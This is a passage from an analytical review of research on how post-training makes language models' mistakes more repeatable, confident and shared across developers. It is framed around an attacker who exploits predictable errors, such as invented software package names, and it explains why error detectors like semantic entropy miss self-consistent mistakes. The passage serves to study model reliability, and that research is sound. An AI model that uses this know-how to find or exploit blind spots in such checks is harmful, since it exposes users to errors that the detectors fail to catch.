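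This split is useful for judging whether a loss of variety is harmful, but it doesn't measure how varied the remaining wrong answers are, which is what matters to an attacker. Suppose a base model gets a question wrong in 8 of 16 answers and makes a different mistake each time. After tuning, it is wrong in only 2 of 16 answers, but it makes the same mistake both times. The model has clearly improved, and most of the variety it lost consisted of errors, but its remaining mistake is easier to guess.

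Majority voting indirectly shows how scattered those mistakes are. On GSM8K, taking the most common of the base model's 16 answers raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%, so its errors were often too scattered to outvote the correct answer. The finished Think model gained only 0.4 points, but this is weak evidence that its errors were more concentrated, because most of its answers were already correct and voting cannot help on a question where all 16 are wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, voting made every model slightly less accurate.

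*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed models through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and measured the variety of their final answers. Training reduced variety on average across all questions, and reduced it even more on questions the model had not solved. The paper attributes this to the model learning to concentrate on one answer where it succeeds, then doing the same on questions where it fails, so that it concentrates on wrong answers. This evidence is more about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than about preference tuning.

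### What happens without the written reasoning?

Think models might give similar answers because they always reason in a similar way first. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block before each answer, which made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell from 88% to 56% on HumanEval and by 18 points on GSM8K, but variety did not noticeably increase on either benchmark. The mean distance between answers went from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and fell by about half on HumanEval.

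The paper concludes that variety did not recover on any task, but its measurements show an exception for summaries. On Reddit posts, the distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse. A judge model had preferred the Think model's summary to a human reference 38% of the time, and this dropped to 12.5%. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it dropped from 98% to 50%. Much of the extra variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

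On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the model's answers without reasoning were as close in embedding space as before, but they agreed with one another less. Karouzos and colleagues read this as a wider range of wrong answers, which fits the drop in accuracy. Switching off reasoning would therefore make the model less reliable and might make its errors harder to predict, but it would not restore the alternative solutions that training had removed. Because the test did not change the model's weights, learning from written reasoning could still have caused the loss of variety.

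### Supervised fine-tuning can widen a model too

SFT does not necessarily make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead of with a base model. Its measure is the probability that two of a model's answers to the same question match, divided by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

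The paper tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On CodeNet, a collection of programs people wrote to solve set problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The CodeNet ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 when programs were compared by structural similarity instead of exact matches.

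These results don't conflict with the losses in Olmo 3, because they compare models with human programmers rather than with a base model. A model could lose half its variety during post-training and still be more varied than human programmers, so being less varied than the base model doesn't necessarily make it too uniform.

Further SFT on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10% of that level on every survey. Smaller amounts of data could first move a model further away. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level, but on one American survey its ratio rose to 2.22 before it fell back.

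The mathematics shows why. If C is the chance that two answers drawn from the target data match, the expected ratio is

1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C.

Variance is how much the fitted model's probabilities would change if training were repeated on a new sample, and bias is how far their average is from the target. The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only increase sameness. Suppose people split 50–50 between two options, so two people chosen at random agree half the time. A small sample might leave one model at 70–30 and another at 30–70. The average of the two models matches the 50–50 split, but two answers from the same model agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time.

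The alignment term measures whether the bias favours answers that are already common in the target, and it can be negative. If people split 90–10 between two answers, two of them agree 82% of the time, while a model that starts at 50–50 agrees with itself only 50% of the time, so it is over-dispersed. With enough data, the model approaches the target and all three terms shrink. The paper proves that the gap between these two agreement rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, the gap can't exceed 0.1.

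Successful SFT therefore gives a model about as much variety as its examples contain. That can be a lot when the examples are survey answers from thousands of people, but a model that faithfully copies two teacher models with similar habits will have little. Karouzos and colleagues explain the steep loss of variety in the Think line this way.

### When every example takes the same side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested an extreme case in which all of a model's training examples reflected the same value. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposite values, such as personal goals and duty to a group. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model to prefer each value, and left all questions about work and family out of training.

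After SFT alone, copies of Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on practically every new question, including those about work and family. The researchers call this default collapse. Steerability is the share of questions on which a model picks the matching option both when told to take one side and when told to take the other. It fell from 88% to 0.9%. The models had largely lost the ability to tell which option belonged to which side, with success falling from 76% to 11%.

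RLHF and DPO had similar effects, which were stronger with a weaker KL penalty. Under RLHF, 52% of answers took the trained side with the strongest penalty and 92% with the weakest. Dierking and colleagues also reversed some of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With the weakest penalty, the model still took the majority side 93% of the time when a quarter of the labels were reversed, and 70% of the time when 45% were. This supports the argument that preference tuning amplifies majorities, although the effect was considerably weaker when the labels were almost evenly split.

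Models lost less steerability when they answered in their own words. A judge model scored how well they followed an instruction to argue for the side they hadn't been trained to favour, using a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. Llama 3.1's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT, so it could usually still make the opposing case. Models could also regain steerability while keeping a narrow default. When the researchers trained the collapsed models to recognise which option matched a described value, steerability returned to 95%, while 90% of default answers stayed on the trained side.

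Steerability matters for the predictability of errors because it affects how easily a user can move a model away from its usual answer. If extra instructions no longer change that answer, an attacker can rely on it across many versions of a prompt. The experiment is only suggestive evidence of this, because it deliberately used one-sided training and questions about values, which have no wrong answer.

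### Why the usual label misleads

*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) gives the common view that the loss of diversity is a shift caused by "reinforcement-based alignment". This fits the summarization experiment by Kirk and colleagues well and fits part of the Instruct line, but not the Think line, where DPO accounted for 4 of the 66 points lost before reinforcement learning restored a few.

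The label may still be partly right, though indirectly. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers, got its reasoning ability largely from reinforcement learning. If rewards had already narrowed the teachers' outputs, the Think models could have learned that narrowness by imitation, and the loss of diversity would appear to come from SFT. Nobody has separated these possibilities in Olmo 3. Doing so would require training otherwise identical students on teachers with and without reinforcement learning, and also varying the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed, since the Think and Instruct data differ in several other ways, including whether the examples contain written reasoning.

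A developer who skipped DPO to keep more variety would recover very little of the lost variety in the Think line and perhaps a third of it in the Instruct line. The models lost the rest while learning to imitate other models' answers.

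## Does a tuned model repeat the same mistake on every run?

A model's mistakes can become easier to predict without becoming more common. Suppose a base model faces two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and gets question 1 right 60% of the time and question 2 right 40% of the time. Suppose sharpening then raises the odds of its more common answer to each question to the tenth power, the same amplification that turned a 60% majority of raters into 98% of answers.

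| | Base model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 right | 60% | 98.3% |
| Question 2 right | 40% | 1.7% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs share the wrong answer to question 2 | 36% | 97% |

Both models are right half the time. But anyone who sees the sharpened model's answer to question 2 once can be almost certain that other users will get the same answer.

This example has only one possible wrong answer, so any two wrong answers match and the collision index is 1 for both models. The sharpened model is easier to predict only because it is wrong more reliably. When several wrong answers are possible, sharpening also concentrates the errors on the most likely one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and three wrong answers 40%, 30% and 10% of the time. The chance that two of its wrong answers match is 41%. Raising all four probabilities to the tenth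 power and rescaling them increases that chance to 90%.

Real tuning can also change which answer a model prefers, so only measurements can show whether it makes mistakes more repetitive.

### Repeated answers are not always repeated mistakes

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA at a temperature of 1. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster. In a comparison on the first 200 questions, this happened on 28.5% of questions for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B and 1% for its base model. The tuned model's answers formed an average of 3.58 clusters per question, compared with 9.26 for the base model.

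Liu calls these clusters semantic, but the main measure groups answers by spelling. It joins two answers if they share enough pairs of neighbouring letters, and a chain of similar answers counts as one cluster. The answers were also limited to 40 tokens, which left little room for them to differ. Raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the tuned model's rate from 32% to 8% on a sample of 50 questions.

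Measures of meaning disagree on the share of questions for which a model's answers all make the same point. Embeddings put this share at 79% on the full set. When Liu instead grouped answers that imply each other, the tuned Qwen model's share on the 200 questions was between 6% and 9%. That is probably too low, since two long answers can make the same point without implying every detail of each other. The tuned model clearly varies less than its base model by the letter-pair measure, but how often its answers all make the same point remains very uncertain.

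These rates include repeated answers that are correct. For example, one model was asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds and answered ten times, correctly, that they pass harmlessly through the body. Liu does not report how many of the repeated answers were wrong. A judge model marked 45% of answers to the full set as incorrect. If the repeated answers were wrong just as often, about 18% of the questions would have a repeated mistake, but repeated answers may well be more accurate than the others.

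### Mistakes that survive sixteen attempts

Tan and colleagues counted only mistakes, and they classed an error as self-consistent only if all 15 random samples matched the wrong greedy answer. This test is strict, since a model that gives the same wrong answer on 95% of draws has only a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row.

The count also depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a one-word wrong answer 80% of the time and a single alternative the other 20%. All 15 samples would then give the wrong answer 3.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and all 15 samples would give it about 40% of the time.

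They tested five Qwen2.5 models and four Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science exam questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, which change from sample to sample, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but it repeats a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

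The count could stay stable even if the mistakes change, because a larger model could correct some of them and start repeating others that a smaller model made only occasionally. All nine models had already been post-trained, so comparing them cannot show whether post-training caused the repetition. Tan and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

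Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested whether models repeat their confident errors. They asked 22,267 short factual questions and called a wrong answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Such errors made up 2.5% to 9.3% of the tuned models' answers and at most 0.5% of the base models'. The researchers then sampled ten more answers for each of the tuned models' confident errors, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept giving the same false name.

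That figure does not apply to mistakes in general, because Huang and colleagues selected the errors for their high probability. A three-token answer that just meets the threshold has a total probability of 86%, so most samples should repeat it.

A mistake that recurs when someone repeats a question may still disappear when they reword it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the phrasing of a question affected the answers of the RLHF-tuned chat version of Llama 2 more than those of the base version. Tuning could therefore make a mistake more consistent across runs of the same prompt but less consistent across different wordings. An attacker would have to try the phrasings that people are likely to use instead of sampling one prompt many times.

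### Why drawing more samples does not expose the mistake

Many error detectors assume that if a model lacks the information to answer a question, its answers will vary from run to run. One common method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares. Ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 have an entropy of about 1.5 bits, which marks the answer as doubtful. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

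Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and three other detectors on four models. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the range across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
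|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. These errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little, so the detector rates some correct answers as more likely to be wrong than the actual errors. Part of this failure follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors where the sampled answers agreed. Similarly, Liu reports an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on questions whose answers form a single cluster, which is inevitable because all these questions have an entropy of zero.

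The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative because they do not compare samples. Even a classifier trained on hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network, was worse at recognising self-consistent errors. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude more generally that such techniques detect consistency instead of correctness.

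Voting doesn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues took the most common of ten samples from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, its confident errors fell from 324 to 302. They also found that in more than 35% of Mistral-7B's confident errors, the correct token ranked below 50th, so drawing a few more samples would rarely produce it.

#### What a second model adds

The last row of the table is the cross-model probe that Tan and colleagues propose. It feeds the question and the first model's answer into a second model and extracts the second model's hidden states. A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns those hidden states into an error score. The method takes a weighted average of this score and one from the first model's hidden states. The second model only has to process the answer, so the check takes much less compute than drawing ten or twenty new samples. The combined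 score works better than the first model's score alone because a model from another developer rarely makes the same self-consistent error.

Some of the improvement probably comes from using a bigger model. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier scored 0.825 with the model's own hidden states. Adding hidden states from Llama 3.2-3B raised the score to 0.845, and adding those from Llama 3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as the model under test, brought it to 0.869, and the best result came from giving no weight to the 7B model's hidden states.

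#### Can the model check itself?

Asking a model to review its own work may be unreliable too. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often a model agrees with its earlier output when evaluating it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. This kind of consistency differs from giving the same answer on every run.

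They compared ten large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 such tests and on a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with more consistent answers reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. A 0.1 increase in the consistency score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

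Models that were more consistent made more mistakes, but within one model, greater consistency about a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it. So although the analysis has 440 data points, each pairing a model with a concept, the result depends mostly on differences among ten models, which vary in many other ways. The link between consistency and mistakes also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed a single test, which concerned correct answers with incomplete reasoning. They acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. The study is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a safety check, but Mancoridis and Hitzig did not compare models before and after preference tuning.

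### What happens to confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. For a model that answers in free text, confidence can be measured as the share of samples that give its most common answer. In the two-question example, the base model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on one of the two questions. Sharpening raises the 60% to 98% without changing which answer is most common, so accuracy stays at 50% and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 percentage points to 48.

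Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence this way for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make a base model's probabilities match how often its answers are right, provided the model can predict early on which answer it is likely to give. If it puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, and a model can score well on it without this match. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step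 before answering, which Nakkiran and colleagues attribute to the fact that the models could not predict where their reasoning would lead when they started to write.

Poor calibration makes it harder to tell when a model is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. The errors in this comparison were not selected for their consistency, as those in the table of detectors were, so it is better evidence that post-training makes disagreement a weaker sign of error.

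### How much of this does preference tuning cause?

Liu tested Zephyr, an open assistant built on Mistral-7B, to find which training stage causes the collapse. Of 200 questions, the number whose answers formed a single cluster was 0 for the base model, 3 (1.5%) after SFT and 8 (4%) after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, but these counts are small, and the average number of clusters fell almost equally at both stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and then to 8.01 after DPO.

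The effect nearly vanished when Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3. Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 and saw a large increase in confident errors. The table shows both sets of results, and its last column gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Tülu 3 after | Single-cluster questions, out of 200 | Average clusters | Confident errors, out of 22,267 | Confident answers that are wrong |
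|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0 | 9.46 | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 0 | 9.02 | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 1 | 9.31 | 852 | 13% |

By Liu's measure, DPO and reinforcement learning together made the answers slightly more varied. Both studies can be right, because Liu compared the wording of answers up to 40 tokens long, while the other study's answers averaged about three tokens. A model can phrase a sentence in many ways and still put the same name in it. However, high confidence is only a proxy for repetition, and the two studies also used different questions.

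If we take the confident errors at face value, their number rose by 789 from Tülu 3's base model to the finished one. Preference tuning (DPO) contributed the most, at 46% of the increase, followed by reinforcement learning at 29% and SFT at 25%. Confident correct answers also rose, from about 1,400 to 5,500, as one would expect if tuning made the model more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

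#### Weights or chat format?

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Huang and colleagues removed this format to see how much of the increase came from the changed weights.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

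With a plain prompt, only 51% of the increase in confident errors remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. These counts do not support their claim that most of the increase comes from the weights. Whether it comes from the weights or the chat format matters less to an attacker, whose victims will nearly always be using the chat format.

Another table in the same paper gives different counts for Mistral-7B, with 97 confident errors before tuning and 1,366 after. The tables are also inconsistent about whether tuning made the model more or less accurate. Every version shows a large increase in confident errors, but the size of the multiple is unreliable.

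#### Changing only the preference training

Experiments that vary only the preference training are better evidence of a cause. Huang and colleagues ran DPO repeatedly on a Mistral-7B checkpoint that started with 1,615 confident errors. The count barely changed after one pass through the preference data, to 1,630, but after eight passes it had risen to 2,409 and accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%.

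The proposed mechanism comes from the DPO objective. Let Δ be the gap between the two log-ratios in that objective. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is

−β × σ(−βΔ),

which is negative for every finite Δ. A larger gap therefore always lowers the loss, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify it. When the researchers capped the gap, the model had 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy. This is good evidence that extended DPO can cause confident errors, at least in this model. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in its margin between the top two tokens under ordinary DPO.

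The effect of DPO in normal use is harder to judge. Zephyr's developers used about 60,000 preference pairs, whereas this experiment used only 3,000 and made up to ten passes over them. Repeating a small set of pairs may affect a model differently from training on new ones.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data, using a small Qwen3 model. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The preferences were artificial, with the preferred answer taken from the SFT data and the rejected answer either a random wrong label or an empty string. Raters' tastes and mistakes therefore could not have affected the result, so the worse calibration must have come from the training method or its settings. However, the model had already been through instruction tuning, and calibration does not measure how often a model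 repeats the same mistake.

SFT improved calibration in that experiment but raised the number of confident errors in Tülu 3. The training data may explain the difference. Training on labels for the same tasks as the test teaches a model how often each answer is right, while imitating general conversations teaches it to answer fluently whether or not it knows the fact.

There is fairly strong evidence that preference tuning can make a model more confident in its wrong answers, but the evidence that it makes the model repeat them on every run is mostly indirect. A direct test would sample many answers to each question from one model before and after preference tuning, and compare how often it repeats a wrong answer. It would also report separate results for the questions the model gets wrong at both stages.

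#### Reasoning has a similar effect

Althoubi ran that kind of comparison for written reasoning instead of preference tuning, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning first on the same weights. Each model answered every problem in five sets eight times in each mode. The collision index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

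The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so the two modes did not fail on the same problems. When only problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode were counted, nine comparisons had enough data, and the index was higher with reasoning in all nine. Both modes use the same weights, so preference tuning cannot explain the difference. With reasoning, the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%, so there were fewer mistakes to exploit, but the remaining ones were easier to guess.

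## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

On multiple-choice tests, models from different developers choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by guessing at random. The evidence is more mixed for answers that models write in their own words, and researchers have hardly tested whether preference tuning causes the overlap.

### How to tell shared errors from shared accuracy

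Two models can agree on most questions without sharing any particular weakness, because raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each is instead right half the time, their results match on 50%.

One solution is to look only at questions that both models get wrong. If a question has k options and each model guesses independently and uniformly among the wrong ones, their answers match with probability 1/(k − 1).

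Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts right answers as well. It starts with the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o),

where the sum covers all the options o. For two independent models, the expected value is

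expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA is then (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Goel and colleagues interpret a higher CAPA as more similar mistakes, but it can also mean that the same questions are hard for both models. Suppose two models assign probability 1 to the right answer on the same 70% of four-option questions and split their probability evenly among the three wrong options on the rest. The observed agreement is 0.7 + 0.3/3, or 0.80, and the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. CAPA is 0.58, although the models' wrong choices match no more often than chance. Measuring agreement only when both models are wrong avoids this problem but ignores how often they fail together. An attacker who wants to reach users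 of both models needs them to fail on the same question and in the same way.

### What hundreds of models have in common

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which used the published answers from two leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
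| Expected if models guess evenly | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |
| Increase if both have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both are more accurate by one standard deviation | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last two rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding the others constant. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer. On HuggingFace, a shared architecture added 7.6 points. Many entries there are fine-tuned versions of a few open models, so two models with the same architecture probably often started from the same weights. Models from different developers can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers know of no publicly stated connection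 between the two models.

The same researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions, and measured the models' errors against human ratings. The errors of two models from different developers had an average correlation of about 0.65. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants by that model's ratings. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject.

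Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group that came from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both sets of questions.

Models can easily agree more often than they would by guessing evenly among the options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* also used a stricter baseline, which accounts for some wrong options being more popular than others, and still found excess agreement of roughly 0.14 (out of a maximum of 1) among 38 models on ten benchmarks. Part of this excess may come from models failing on the same hard questions, since the baseline assumes that one model's failures do not make another's more likely. Subtracting the effect of popular wrong options makes sense when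 looking for the cause of shared mistakes, but an attacker benefits from those mistakes whatever their cause.

### When the test creates the agreement

Multiple-choice questions can make models look alike for reasons unrelated to shared beliefs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and rotated the order of the options. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, and this preference stayed with the letter when the options moved. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, though a smaller excess remained without that model. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that GPT-4o sometimes strongly favoured one option even when the prompt left out the question, so the wording of the options alone can lead a model to favour one.

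Models can also appear to make the same mistakes because the answer key is flawed. Bradley compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question, and found that every pair shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

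A few flawed questions could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, because they make up a larger share of the errors that better models have in common. Suppose 5 of 100 four-option questions have a wrong answer key, and every model gives the same correct answer to them, which is marked wrong. On the other 95, models fail independently and choose a wrong option at random. Two models that each fail on half of those 95 will give the same answer on about 45% of the questions marked wrong for both. For two models that each fail on only a tenth, the figure rises to about 89%, because most of their shared errors come from the flawed questions.

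Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, report one of the highest rates of agreement. They gave 15 models 305 four-option questions and found that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The chance baseline for this figure is probably higher than one third, the probability of picking a given wrong option when guessing among the three. If the figure is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is 100% whenever only one model fails, and random guessing would produce 67% when two models fail and 63% when three do.

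Some of the questions were also unfair. Of the ten hardest, two referred to a government resolution that the models did not receive, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training data ended, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". These flaws affect only a few of the 305 questions, so they are unlikely to account for most of the agreement.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by ability more than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They based the clusters on all answers, including correct ones, so accuracy must explain part of the clustering. Opus was right on 87% of the questions and Gemini on 90.5%, which means they had to agree on at least 77%.

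A smaller comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusted for the models' tendencies to choose certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both failed on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them (67%), compared with the 31% expected given those tendencies. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, but flawed questions could account for some of it. On one question, for example, all four models in the comparison chose D, although the official answer was B.

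### What happens when models answer in their own words?

Two models can be wrong in many more ways when they have no list of options to choose from. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors recurred in Llama3.1-70B. That figure and the 87% in the Colombian test aren't directly comparable because they measure different things.

Suppose that, on each of 100 questions, one model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and a second model gets 60 of the questions right. On the other 40, the second model's usual answer matches the first model's error 24 times, but it gives that answer in every sample on only 10 of those 24. The overlap is 10% (10 of 100) by the method of Tan and colleagues, and 60% (24 of 40) if we count only the questions that both models usually get wrong.

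The rates of agreement expected by chance also differ. Two models that each pick a wrong name at random from thousands of possibilities would almost never match, so 9.6% may be far above chance. The figure comes from a single pair of models, the second five times as large as the first. It is still good evidence that most of one model's fixed errors do not recur in the same fixed form in other models. Some do, and a few of these can be useful to an attacker, such as the software package names that all five models in one test invented.

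Numerical answers seem to overlap more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

This correlation is hard to interpret because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters' errors on the same event both include its outcome, so the errors can be correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, so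 the correlation between the errors is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84.

Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is more convincing evidence that they make similar mistakes.

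*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates carry only as much information as about 1.65 independent ones (30/(1 + 29 × 0.59)). Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the shared error, since removing the 5.5% of questions whose answers the researchers flagged as possibly wrong changed its average by about 5%. The size of the true answer explains more, since adjusting for it lowered the correlation between the models' average errors from 0.83 to 0.69.

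Multiple-choice questions therefore exaggerate how much models have in common, but models also share errors on questions that don't list answer options. The overlap appears larger when a wrong answer can only be too high or too low than when the answer is a name or a phrase.

### Can other models catch the mistake?

If models failed independently, a majority vote among them would remove most errors. The 15 models in the Colombian test were right about 75% of the time on average, and 15 independent models with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% of the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

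Voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help holds only for someone who already knows which model is best.

Ning Liu reached a more favourable result in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen itself, then solved the problem once each without seeing those solutions, and Liu used their most common answer to select one of the 12. The study compared this method with a vote among the 12 solutions and with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions written by others. The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right and, in the last column, how often the four models that solved the problems all gave the same wrong answer.

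| Test | Vote among one model's solutions | Best trained verifier | Four-model consensus | All four share a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0% |
| GPQA (science) | 33.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8 | not tested | 46.2 | 14.3% |

The consensus matched or beat every verifier, but its leads over the best verifier on MATH-500 and GPQA were small enough to be chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the consensus's 20-point lead over voting there is six problems. *LLMs as a Jury* notes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the models' abilities are very unequal, as they were in the Colombian test.

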